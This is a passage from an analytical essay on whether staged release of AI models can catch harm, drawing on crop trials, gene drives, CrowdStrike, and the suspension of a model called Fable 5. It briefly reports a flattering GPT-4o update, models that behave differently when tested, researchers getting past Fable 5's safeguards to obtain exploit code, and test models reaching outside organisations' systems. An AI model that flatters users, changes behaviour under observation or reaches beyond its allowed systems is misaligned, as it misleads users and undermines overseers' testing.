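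Under the Code, signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk in advance for the main dangers, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. If the risks are not acceptable, they must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting it or withdrawing it. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle. In identifying systemic risks, developers are also expected to consider how fast people are adopting their models. This is fairly close to Taleb and colleagues' concern with speed, though the Code treats speed as one consideration and not as a reason to refuse release.

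A crop developer needs written consent from a public authority before planting a trial and again before selling seed. An AI developer under the Code instead sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it concludes that the risks are acceptable, it can release the model straight from internal testing to hundreds of millions of users. It sends its report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases if it supplies an interim report.

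The Code is stricter about later changes. If a developer deliberately alters a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier safety case, for instance by giving it new tools, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before users get the change. But the developer decides whether a change is large enough to need that assessment, and the Code does not require a trial with a few users first.

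## What an early stage of release can and cannot reveal

A developer who releases a model to a few users first is running a statistical test. The developer counts the harms in that sample and uses the count to predict what will happen when everyone has the model. A larger sample makes the prediction more precise, but the prediction still leaves out any harm that nobody thought to count, or that appears only after the stage has ended or when most people are using the model.

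### What a clean stage rules out

Suppose each user has a probability p of suffering some serious harm during the stage, independently of the others. The probability that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

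Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under statisticians' rule of three, if 10,000 users finish a stage without a single case of a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean 360,000 cases among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero, but the stage has not ruled out harm on that scale.

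A bigger stage lowers the limit. If the stage covers a share s of all N users, then n = sN, and the limit on the number of people harmed after full release is

(3 / sN) × N = 3 / s

If no one is harmed in a stage with 1% of users, full release could still harm 300 people, and if the stage has only 0.1% of users, it could harm 3,000. These figures don't depend on the total number of users, which cancels out of the calculation.

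A limit of 300 cases is tolerable if the harm is a spoiled dinner, but probably not if it is a death. If one case would be ruinous, the limit has to be below one, and 3 / s is below one only when s is greater than 3. The developer would need a trial without a single case on more than three times as many people as will ever use the model. So counting users who weren't harmed can't establish, at this level of confidence, that a model carries no risk of ruin. That assurance has to come from an argument about what the model can do, or from barriers that would keep the damage local.

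The rule also assumes that somebody notices and reports every case. If users report only one case in ten, the limit is ten times as high, and the absence of reports from 10,000 users is consistent with harm to 3.6 million people. The rule further assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 users work for 100 companies, and the fault depends on how a company has connected the model to its own software. The stage then contains 100 separate trials rather than 10,000, and the absence of reports shows only that the fault probably affects no more than about 3% of companies.

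Many harms also happen without any AI. If one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given month, 10,000 users will have about ten crises even if the model has no effect. The developer therefore needs to compare users of the new version with a group of the same size on the old version. If the new version doubled the risk, its users would have about 20 crises and the other group about 10, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. With 12 million people in each group, the developer could reliably detect a rise of about 4%, provided it had some way of learning about the crises.

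### A crash that a small stage would have caught

Some faults can be detected without statistics. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to the technology news site The Stack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update went out at 04:09 UTC and the company reversed it 78 minutes later. Machines that came online after that were unaffected. It took ten days for the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online to return to about 99% of its level before the update.

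The update was a data file specifying which suspicious behaviour CrowdStrike's software should look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it caused the crash. The software's definition of this type of file listed 21 values to check, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble, because every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The file of 19 July required a specific value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A program that checked each file before release had approved this one because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

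CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the software itself. Its own staff used each version first, then early adopters, and then everyone else, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the data files, which it describes as configuration data rather than code and uses to counter new attacks quickly.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in 1,000 of the machines that later crashed, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. Because the file crashed nearly every machine that tried to use it, even ten machines would have been enough to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike has since started releasing new files in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively wider groups, with a wait at each step to collect data.

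The case also shows that a stage tests a product only under the conditions that occur during that stage. The software version that contained the mismatch went through the company's staged process before its general release in February. It then passed a stress test in March, and four data files that used the new feature worked normally in March and April. The mismatch went unnoticed through nearly five months of use because no file had yet required the 21st value. Corn with Texas cytoplasm likewise did well until race T arrived.

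Applying the CrowdStrike case to AI is an inference, because the faulty file was not an AI model. A provider that releases a new model in stages but then changes the model's instructions for everyone at once leaves the same gap CrowdStrike did. A fault that caused no problems in conversation could also start causing them months later, when the provider connects the model to a new tool.

### A user test that favoured the flattering model

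OpenAI ran a small user test before it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the results counted in the update's favour. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts describes how the company reviewed new versions. Automated evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experts inside the company spent a long time talking to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people.

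The A/B test recorded signs of whether people liked the new model: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The model did well on these measures and on most of the automated evaluations. Nothing in the process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results from automated evaluations and A/B tests, and later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought that putting those results ahead of the testers' impressions was the company's biggest mistake.

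The test was probably worse than uninformative, because users' approval had helped both to train the update and to decide whether it was fit for release. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for people.

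Testing with more users would not have corrected this. Suppose 52% of people prefer the new, flattering version when they see two answers side by side. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the result is unclear. With 100,000, it is about 0.3 points, and the developer can correctly conclude that people prefer the new version but still not know whether it is safe to release.

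After the full release, OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback for two days before it was clear that something was wrong. Neither account says which of these revealed the problem. The full release was more informative, plausibly because people could describe the problem in their own words, which a thumbs-down doesn't allow.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a release. These volunteers would give fuller comments than a random sample, but they would be less representative of the public. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It concluded that no launch is small, given how many people rely on ChatGPT for personal advice.

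### Harm that arrives after the stage has ended

OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Agreeable answers can please a user at first but do harm over months by leading to bad decisions. The rule of three doesn't cover such delayed harms, because it applies only to harms that have had time to appear.

Suppose 10,000 people use a new model for two weeks each. Their combined 20,000 weeks of use is about what 385 people would accumulate in a year. The two groups are equally informative about a sudden failure that is as likely in one week as in another. But only the group that used the model for a year would provide any evidence about a harm that takes six months of regular use to develop. A two-week stage would provide no evidence about such a harm even with a hundred million users.

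Developers can make a stage long enough to reveal a harm if they know roughly how long the harm takes to appear. For an unknown harm they would have to guess, and the guess can be very wrong. Diethylstilbestrol, a drug prescribed to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters a generation later. In AI, gradual harms such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a professional skill are the most likely to appear only after a stage has ended. Someone who has stopped practising a skill may not notice the loss until the tool is unavailable.

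### Harm that depends on how many others are exposed

A threshold harm is absent or slight at small scale and appears only when a large share of a population is exposed. It is the non-linear response to harm from the crop argument, applied to a release. Let s again be the share of people with the new model and let H be the harm when everyone has it. If harm grows with the square of the share, the harm at share s is

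H × s²

If harm grows with the square of the share of users, a stage with 1% of users produces one ten-thousandth of the full harm, H. A developer who expects harm to be proportional to the share multiplies the result by 100 and predicts a total of H / 100, which is too low by a factor of 100. If harm grows with the cube of the share, the prediction is too low by a factor of 10,000.

A large sample does not correct the error, because the error comes from the sample's share of all users. One per cent of ChatGPT's users is 12 million people, which is enough to measure the harm of a 1% release very precisely, but that figure does not measure the harm of a release to everyone.

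Several release steps are better than one. In the table, harm is assumed to grow with the square of the share released, reaching 10,000 units at full release.

| Share of users | Harm at that step | Full-scale harm predicted by simple proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 5% | 25 | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If harm were proportional to the share, each step would give the same prediction. Here the prediction rises fivefold between the first two steps, so a developer who compared them would have good reason to stop. But this comparison works only if the harm at the early steps is large enough to measure, and one unit in 10,000 may easily go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations.

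Harm with a sharp threshold gives no such warning. In the earlier example, where each hospital can take 20% more patients, the working hospitals can cover for the others until about one in six fails. If 5% of hospitals used a model in the first stage and all of those hospitals failed, the problem would look manageable. If the developer then expanded to 20% and the same fault struck again, the remaining hospitals could not take all the patients.

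Comparing users with a control group can also miss harm. If AI systems trade alike and move a market price, people on the old version face the same price as people on the new one. Both groups suffer equally, so the comparison shows no difference, even if the harm is large. It can miss a loss of collective variety for the same reason, because each person's story may be better while the choice of stories narrows for both groups.

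A developer could look for this kind of harm by giving the new version to nearly everyone in one small, fairly closed system, such as a single company or school district, and comparing it with similar systems that kept the old version. Only a few people would be exposed. The test would not reveal harms that appear only across a national market or a whole culture, and it would put the chosen system at greater risk than releasing the version to a scattered sample would.

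### People outside the user base, and people who wait

A provider mostly learns about its own users. It can count their complaints, but it may never hear from a job applicant whom a model unfairly ranked last, or from someone who lost money to a fraudulent email that a model wrote. The user who sent the email may have rated the answer positively. Comparing users who have the new model with a control group would also miss the email's victims, because it can go to anyone, including people in the control group and people who have never used the product.

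Deliberate misuse is hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose 50 people in the world have the skill and intention to do something terrible with a new model. A random 1% of users would include none of them about 60% of the time, since 0.99^50 is roughly 0.6. A stage limited to vetted users should include none. Any who did get early access might wait, because an attack during the stage could let the developer fix the weakness before the model reached more computers and victims. As with GPT-2, the most capable attackers are also the hardest to observe. Paid experts who try to misuse the model can find some of the weaknesses that the stage misses, as long as they think of the same attacks.

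Some AI models also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a stage that looks like a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### What Britain found by planting whole fields

Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations came closer than most crop trials to testing for these harder harms. The government had paused the commercial growing of herbicide-tolerant crops because conservationists feared the crops would harm farmland wildlife. If farmers sprayed the crops with more powerful weedkillers, fewer weeds would survive, which could leave less food for insects and for the birds that eat insects and seeds.

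The researchers used roughly 60 to 70 fields for each crop, on working farms across the country, and split each field in two. The farmer sowed one half, chosen at random, with an engineered variety and the other with an ordinary one, and managed each half as he would commercially. Because the halves shared soil, weather and farmer, the researchers could attribute consistent differences between them to the crop and the way the farmer sprayed it. They counted weeds, weed seeds, and insects and other small animals in the crop and at the edges of the fields.

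They published the results for the three spring-sown crops in 2003 and for winter oilseed rape in 2005.

| Crop | Weeds in the engineered half | Bees and butterflies in the engineered half |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Fewer weeds and weed seeds | Fewer of both |
| Spring oilseed rape | Fewer weeds and weed seeds | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | More weeds and weed seeds | More of both at some times of year |
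| Winter oilseed rape | Similar total, but fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses | Fewer of both |

The researchers attributed the differences to the weedkillers rather than to genetic modification itself. In maize, unlike the other crops, the engineered half had more weeds, because most farmers sprayed the ordinary half with atrazine, which killed more weeds than the product they used on the engineered half. The European Union was about to withdraw atrazine, so part of that advantage depended on a comparison that would soon be out of date. In March 2004 the government decided to oppose commercial growing of the beet and the spring oilseed rape if they were managed as in the trials, and to accept the maize with conditions.

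Small plots would probably have missed much of this. Weeds and insects vary enormously from one field to the next, and the researchers had planned for about 60 fields per crop so that they would have a good chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of fields. With N fields, therefore, the smallest ratio they could have detected equally reliably is about

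1.5^√(60/N)

This comes to 2.25 for 15 fields and nearly 5 for four fields. A trial on four fields could easily have missed a loss of half the butterflies.

More small plots would not have been a full substitute. Bees and butterflies fly from one small plot to another, which blurs the difference between them. The effect also depended on how ordinary farmers used the new weedkiller, and specialists tending a research plot might have sprayed differently. Above all, somebody had to decide to count weeds and butterflies, because a trial that measured only yield and crop health could have looked like a complete success.

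These trials detected harm to wildlife, which plays no part in the decision to buy seed, but they could not fully test for a threshold. Each engineered half-field lay in countryside where nearly everything else was conventional, so a butterfly that found too little food could move next door. If most of Britain's farmers had switched, butterflies would have had fewer places to go, and populations might have fallen by more than the half-fields implied. Birds range over much larger areas than a split field, so the researchers could observe their food supply but not directly measure what would happen to their numbers.

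An AI developer could copy the main features of the design by comparing the new version with the old one in real workplaces and measuring effects on people who never use the product, such as a hospital's patients or a school's pupils. It would need enough workplaces, because a trial with 10,000 employees in four hospitals still covers only four hospitals.

### How experts rate staged deployment

Most of the evidence on how well staged release works for AI consists of cases and opinions. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that AI providers could take, including deploying powerful models in stages. Regardless of their field, respondents rated each measure's effectiveness against four kinds of risk.

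| Risk | Experts who agreed that staged deployment would be effective |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 62% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% |
| Bias and discrimination | 58% |
| Damage to democratic processes | 51% |

Between 24% and 32% of the experts strongly agreed, depending on the risk. Fewer than 2% thought staged release was technically infeasible, and 41% included it among the ten measures they thought would work best together.

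That support is clear but moderate. Staging ranked 21st of the 27 measures for critical sectors, 22nd for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and near the middle for the other two. Support was much stronger for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, with 70% to 91% agreement, and for risk assessments before deployment, with 70% to 86%. Almost two-thirds of the experts put external audits in their top ten. Incident reports and staging would work well together, because a developer learns little from a stage if nobody reports what went wrong.

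The gap between 62% and 51% looks consistent with the idea that staged release is poor at revealing slow, society-wide harm, but it is a difference of only eight people. The survey asked whether a measure would reduce risk, not whether it would reveal harm. Some experts may have rated staging highly against biological weapons because it delays most people's access to a dangerous ability.

The sample was not random, and only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey. Another 29 started but did not finish. Academics and non-profit staff made up about 80% of respondents and people in industry about 8%, so probably few of the people rating staged deployment had ever run one. Twenty-nine respondents specialised in AI safety and only eight in critical infrastructure.

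Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Several participants objected that these were large assumptions, and Uuk and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated how well the measures would work in practice. They did not weigh costs, so experts who judged a measure effective did not necessarily want it adopted. Some experts also warned that assessments before deployment can't foresee every risk, and that audits may be inadequate for long-term or systemic risks. Several wanted A/B tests of models in active use to measure their real-world effects. The GPT-4o update suggests that such tests need better measures than user satisfaction.

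### Which harms a stage detects

The table assumes a stage in which a provider gives the finished model to a small random share of its users.

| Type of harm | Does the stage detect it? | What would improve detection |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure for most users, such as the CrowdStrike crash | Yes, even with very few users | A pause before the next step |
| Immediate but rare harm | Very probably, if its rate is at least 3 in n; less reliably below that | More users and reliable reporting |
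| A rise in a problem that is already common | Yes, if the groups are large enough | A control group and data on the problem |
| Harm that users enjoy or overlook, such as flattery | Not through ratings or usage | A direct measure of the harm, and weight for expert judgement |
| A dormant fault | Not until something triggers it | Tests that deliberately vary the conditions |
| Delayed harm | Not if it takes longer than the stage | A longer stage |
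| Threshold harm | No, or the stage greatly understates it | Several rising steps, or full use within one small system |
| Harm to non-users | Rarely | Measurements outside the user base |
| Deliberate misuse | Poorly, because capable attackers may be absent or waiting | Experts who try to misuse the model, and monitoring after full release |

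## Whether an early stage stays contained and can be undone

Premise 4 of the ruin argument is that nothing stops or reverses a new version's faults in time. Staged release answers this premise only if a failure in an early stage stays inside that stage and the developer can reverse it. Biologists modelled gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations, and found that a very small release can escape containment and be impossible to reverse.

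### A trial with ten animals

An animal passes any one copy of a gene to about half its offspring, so an altered gene that harms its carriers usually dies out. A gene drive gets around this by copying itself. When an animal inherits one altered and one ordinary copy, the drive cuts the ordinary one, and the cell often repairs the cut by using the altered copy as a template. The animal then has two altered copies, so nearly all its offspring can inherit the change. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive pests. According to *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017), New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering gene drives to do so.

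The cell sometimes repairs the cut differently and leaves a version of the gene that the drive can't cut again. Some commentators had suggested that this resistance would keep an escaped drive from getting far. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, tested the idea with a mathematical model. Let P be the chance that a cut ends in copying, and let f be a carrier's number of offspring as a fraction of an ordinary animal's. While the drive is rare, each generation multiplies it by about f(1 + P), so it tends to spread if

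f(1 + P) > 1

In published experiments, P typically ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could spread while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to 27%.

A drive can still die out by chance when only a few animals carry it, so Noble and colleagues also simulated small releases. With P at 0.5 and carriers having 10% fewer offspring, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. They then divided the population into five groups and released the drive in one of them. When an average of one animal moved between groups every two generations, the drive was virtually certain to escape into another group. Resistance kept the drive from taking over completely, but only after it had reached about 35% of the population on average.

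These results are a problem for testing gene drives in stages. The US National Academies had tentatively endorsed field trials as one step in a staged strategy, but Noble and colleagues warn that a drive released in such a trial could spread across national borders, even from an island that looks isolated. Noble, Min and colleagues (2019) point out in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* that by the time a trial shows a drive spreading well through a large wild population, the drive has already spread. A small trial of this kind differs from a full release mainly in how long the drive takes to spread.

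The evidence comes from models and covers only drives meant to alter a population. A drive meant to wipe out a population might destroy its hosts before it could spread to another. Species with large families also need bigger releases. For one mosquito species that carries malaria, correcting for family size raises the model's figure from ten animals to about 33, which is still very few. Taleb and colleagues' claim that engineered organisms carry systemic risk even in small amounts therefore fits gene drives much better than crops. An ordinary engineered crop has no mechanism that copies its new gene into nearly all the offspring of the wild plants it crosses with.

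### A drive that runs out

In 2019, Noble and colleagues proposed a "daisy-chain" gene drive that stops by itself. They split the drive into several parts, ideally on separate chromosomes. In a three-part version, part C makes part B spread, and B makes part A spread. Part A carries the trait that the researchers want. Nothing makes C spread, so carriers pass it on at the ordinary rate and natural selection slowly removes it. B then stops spreading and disappears, followed by A.

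They compared this design with an ordinary drive by simulating five populations in a row, with a little interbreeding between neighbours. In both cases they released the drive only in the first population. The table gives the highest frequency the trait reached.

| Population | Ordinary gene drive | Daisy-chain drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (release site) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
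| 3 | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
| 4 and 5 | Nearly 100% | Almost none |

The daisy-chain drive spared the distant populations, but it still changed most of the neighbouring one, where nobody had released anything. Noble and colleagues say the design can't by itself keep engineered genes from crossing a border. It could also fail if a rearrangement of DNA moved a piece of one part into a part further along, because the chain could then close into a loop that sustains itself and spreads like an ordinary drive. Noble's team designed components to make this less likely, but wrote that others would still have to test the resulting drive's stability in large animal populations. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, a review of European guidance on engineered insects, describes daisy-chain drives as theoretical.

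De Haas, Kläy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modelling daisy quorum drive* that a gene drive that can take hold from a few animals can also expand beyond its target population. Drives that need a large starting share of the population spill over less, but researchers have to release many more animals to start them, so the smallest release is not always the best contained.

A trial plan sets how many animals researchers release and where, but the design of the drive determines how far the change spreads afterwards. An ordinary drive can spread beyond the trial despite careful planning, while a self-limiting one offers some protection even if the plan is careless. These biologists don't discuss AI, so applying the lesson to AI is an inference. Gene drives copy themselves, whereas people normally have to copy AI models, but the two can be compared by what they depend on to keep going. A hosted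 model depends on its provider to keep running it, much as part A of a self-limiting drive depends on parts B and C. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run the model without the developer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a new hosted model from all its users within a day of a US government order. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with the restricted Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,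 so it shut off both models for everybody. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their technique led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that it knew of no harmful result, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such evidence.

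Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The trade publication CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new safeguards. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

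The episode is strong evidence that a provider can quickly end access to a hosted model, and two earlier cases support this. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay on the day of its release in 2016, after users had manipulated it into giving offensive replies. Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people within days of launching the feature in February 2024. Shah (2026), an information scientist, describes both cases in *Ship It, Then Apologize*.

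The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence that a provider would act in time. It began with a report from researchers, and Anthropic knew of no harm to users, so the case doesn't show how soon anyone would have noticed such harm. The withdrawal was also broader than the order, which concerned foreign nationals. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. To withdraw a model only from the people it endangers, a provider has to know who they are.

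Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people could return to what they had used the week before. But Shah writes that people built workflows on Fable 5 within days and that businesses needed replacements within the week. He calls for "real reversibility", meaning that developers should build products that can be turned off without stranding the people who depend on them.

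The ruin argument supports this demand for a reason that Shah doesn't give. A provider that withdraws a model takes it from every user at the same moment, so the rollback can cause a correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on one model and can't work without it. If the provider finds a serious fault, it must either leave the fault in all of them or stop all of them. The provider is unlikely to face that choice three days after release, but it might once hospitals have used the model for three years. Withdrawal still works as well as it did at the start, but it does more harm as people come to depend on the model. A hospital can limit that harm by keeping an earlier model ready and practising the change.

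### Weights that nobody can recall

A provider can withdraw a hosted model only as long as nobody else has the weights. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by offering a hosted version before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI had planned to publish them anyway, so the leak mostly shortened a stage. If a developer meant to keep the weights private, a leak would make a reversible release irreversible. Solaiman also warns that a developer who lets only approved people download a model can't fully monitor whether they pass it on, although the restriction still creates a barrier.

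The developer can't recall or correct a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer also can't limit how heavily anyone uses it or investigate abuse.

Developers of open-weight models don't know how many copies exist. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Elsewhere it puts the total at over 3 billion. Neither figure measures how many copies are in use. Automated software inflates the count by downloading the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one. The uncounted local copies are the bigger problem for a recall, because the developer can't find them.

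People also modify models and publish the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the hosting site Hugging Face and includes a family tree of an IBM language model with 146 derivatives. People modify derivatives too, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from the original. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models whose safeguards users had deliberately removed. Others had reposted each one an average of 2.4 times, so copies remain available even if the original upload is taken down.

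A recall could still reach most copies. Suppose 1,000 people have the weights, and each of them would delete their copy on request with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. About ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none would is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or 0.004%. Whether ten copies matter depends on the harm. If the model gives bad medical advice, and the damage grows with the number of people using it, a recall that removes 99% of the copies has removed most of the danger. If one skilled attacker with one copy could cause a disaster, the recall has achieved little. The irreversibility of open weights therefore matters most for harms that a single copy is enough to cause.

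Technical remedies exist but are limited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways of marking weights so that copies remain recognisable after modification. The marks could help investigators trace a harm to its source, but users can defeat them with some effort, and recognising a copy doesn't remove it. The nearest equivalent to a daisy-chain drive would be a model that resists retraining for harmful purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes such "tamper resistant" models a research goal. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged technical safeguards for open-weight models still immature.

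Until that changes, a developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to do the staging before publishing them, while it can still stop. It can first run the model as a hosted service, and it can retrain a copy for harmful tasks to find out what others could make it do.

Irreversibility also protects users. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working on 12 June, whatever order the developer received. With such a copy as a backup, it could be safe to withdraw a faulty hosted model, provided the two models don't share the fault.

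### How long rivals leave a stage

A developer can hold back its own model but not its competitors'. A restricted stage meant to keep a dangerous ability from the public effectively ends when someone else publishes a model with the same ability. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put leading open-weight models less than a year behind leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts the gap at several months.

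These estimates cover capabilities in general, and the gap in a particular skill can be smaller. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology that could be misused. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that other leading open-weight models performed about as well. If so, OpenAI's release, though irreversible, added little to an ability that was already public.

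When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it similarly found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 and reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Suspending Fable 5 therefore did little to keep that ability from anyone. This doesn't mean Kimi K2.7 is as capable as Fable 5 overall, because much weaker models could reproduce the code too.

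If a developer restricts a model for T months and rivals are L months behind, the restriction keeps the ability from the public for roughly

min(T, L)

months, whichever of the two is shorter. With rivals six months behind, a developer that holds its model back for two years gets no more protection than one that holds it back for six months. The limit also affects what a stage can reveal about slow harms. If a harm takes a year of regular use to appear, the public will have had similar models for six months by the time the first users show it.

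A six-month head start can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to make repairs, as Anthropic intended with Mythos. A stage meant to catch accidents in one version can also work even when rivals are close behind. For example, a longer trial with a better test could have caught OpenAI's flattering update. Competition directly weakens staging against misuse, but it weakens staging against accidents mainly by giving developers a reason to hurry. Shah thinks the industry's pace already leaves no room to watch a finished model for a month.

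### Tests that reach the outside world

Developers test a model internally before it has any users, which corresponds to the laboratory and greenhouse stage of the European crop rule. This stage is not always contained. In 2026 several developers reported that models under evaluation had reached the systems of outside organisations.

Even a test without users may affect people who never agreed to take part if the model can act on computers. The number of people affected depends on what the model can connect to, so a developer can't measure the size of such a stage by counting users. The test then meets one condition for being local, because the new model has a tiny share of the market, but not the other, because nothing separates the model from everyone else.

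Gene-drive researchers face the same problem in their laboratories, since a few escaped insects could start the same spread in the wild as a field trial. Two precautions work even if insects escape. Noble and colleagues suggest that laboratories may want to avoid building self-propagating drives for species that live wild in their region. Alternatively, a laboratory can split the drive so that the part that spreads depends on another part that doesn't.

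By inference, an AI developer could test its most capable models on machines that are not connected to outside networks, or withhold the tools a model would need to do damage elsewhere. The more a test restricts the model, the less it resembles real use, so some faults will appear only after the developer lifts the restrictions. The developer can reduce this risk by lifting one restriction at a time, as the crop rule requires, and by treating the first connection to the internet as a release in its own right.

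### Withdrawing a model and undoing its effects

When a provider withdraws a model, this prevents new harm from the model but doesn't undo what it has already done. Likewise, in the gene-drive simulations, even where resistance eventually beat the drive, the resistant versions of the gene that the drive had created remained, so on average most of the population ended up permanently changed. Researchers could release a second drive to reverse the first, but *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* notes that this would leave new engineered DNA in the population.

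Suppose a fault in an AI product exposes the private data of 1,000 people a day. The provider notices after five days and takes another day to withdraw the product. Withdrawal prevents further leaks, but it can't undo the exposure of the 6,000 people already affected. If the fault had instead stopped 1,000 people a day from logging in, they could all have logged in once the provider fixed it. In both cases, a faster rollback would have limited the harm.

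Measures that make a release easier to reverse can add to this kind of exposure. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. That should help it notice misuse and respond, but if someone stole the data, rolling back the release would not recover it.

Skill loss develops more slowly and is easier to repair, at least while enough people remain who can teach the skill. A doctor who has stopped reading scans unaided won't regain the skill as soon as the provider withdraws the model, but may regain it with practice. If the whole profession has stopped reading scans unaided, nobody is left to run the training.

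Dependence is the most serious of these effects for premise 4 because it makes the next withdrawal harder. Users' complaints brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT, and some of those users may have had good reasons to prefer it. But a provider that finds a fault in a popular model will face the same pressure to keep it, and flattery is a fault that makes people like a model more. A developer could measure dependence during an early stage by taking the model away for a few days and seeing whether people can still do their work.

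### The incidents of 2026

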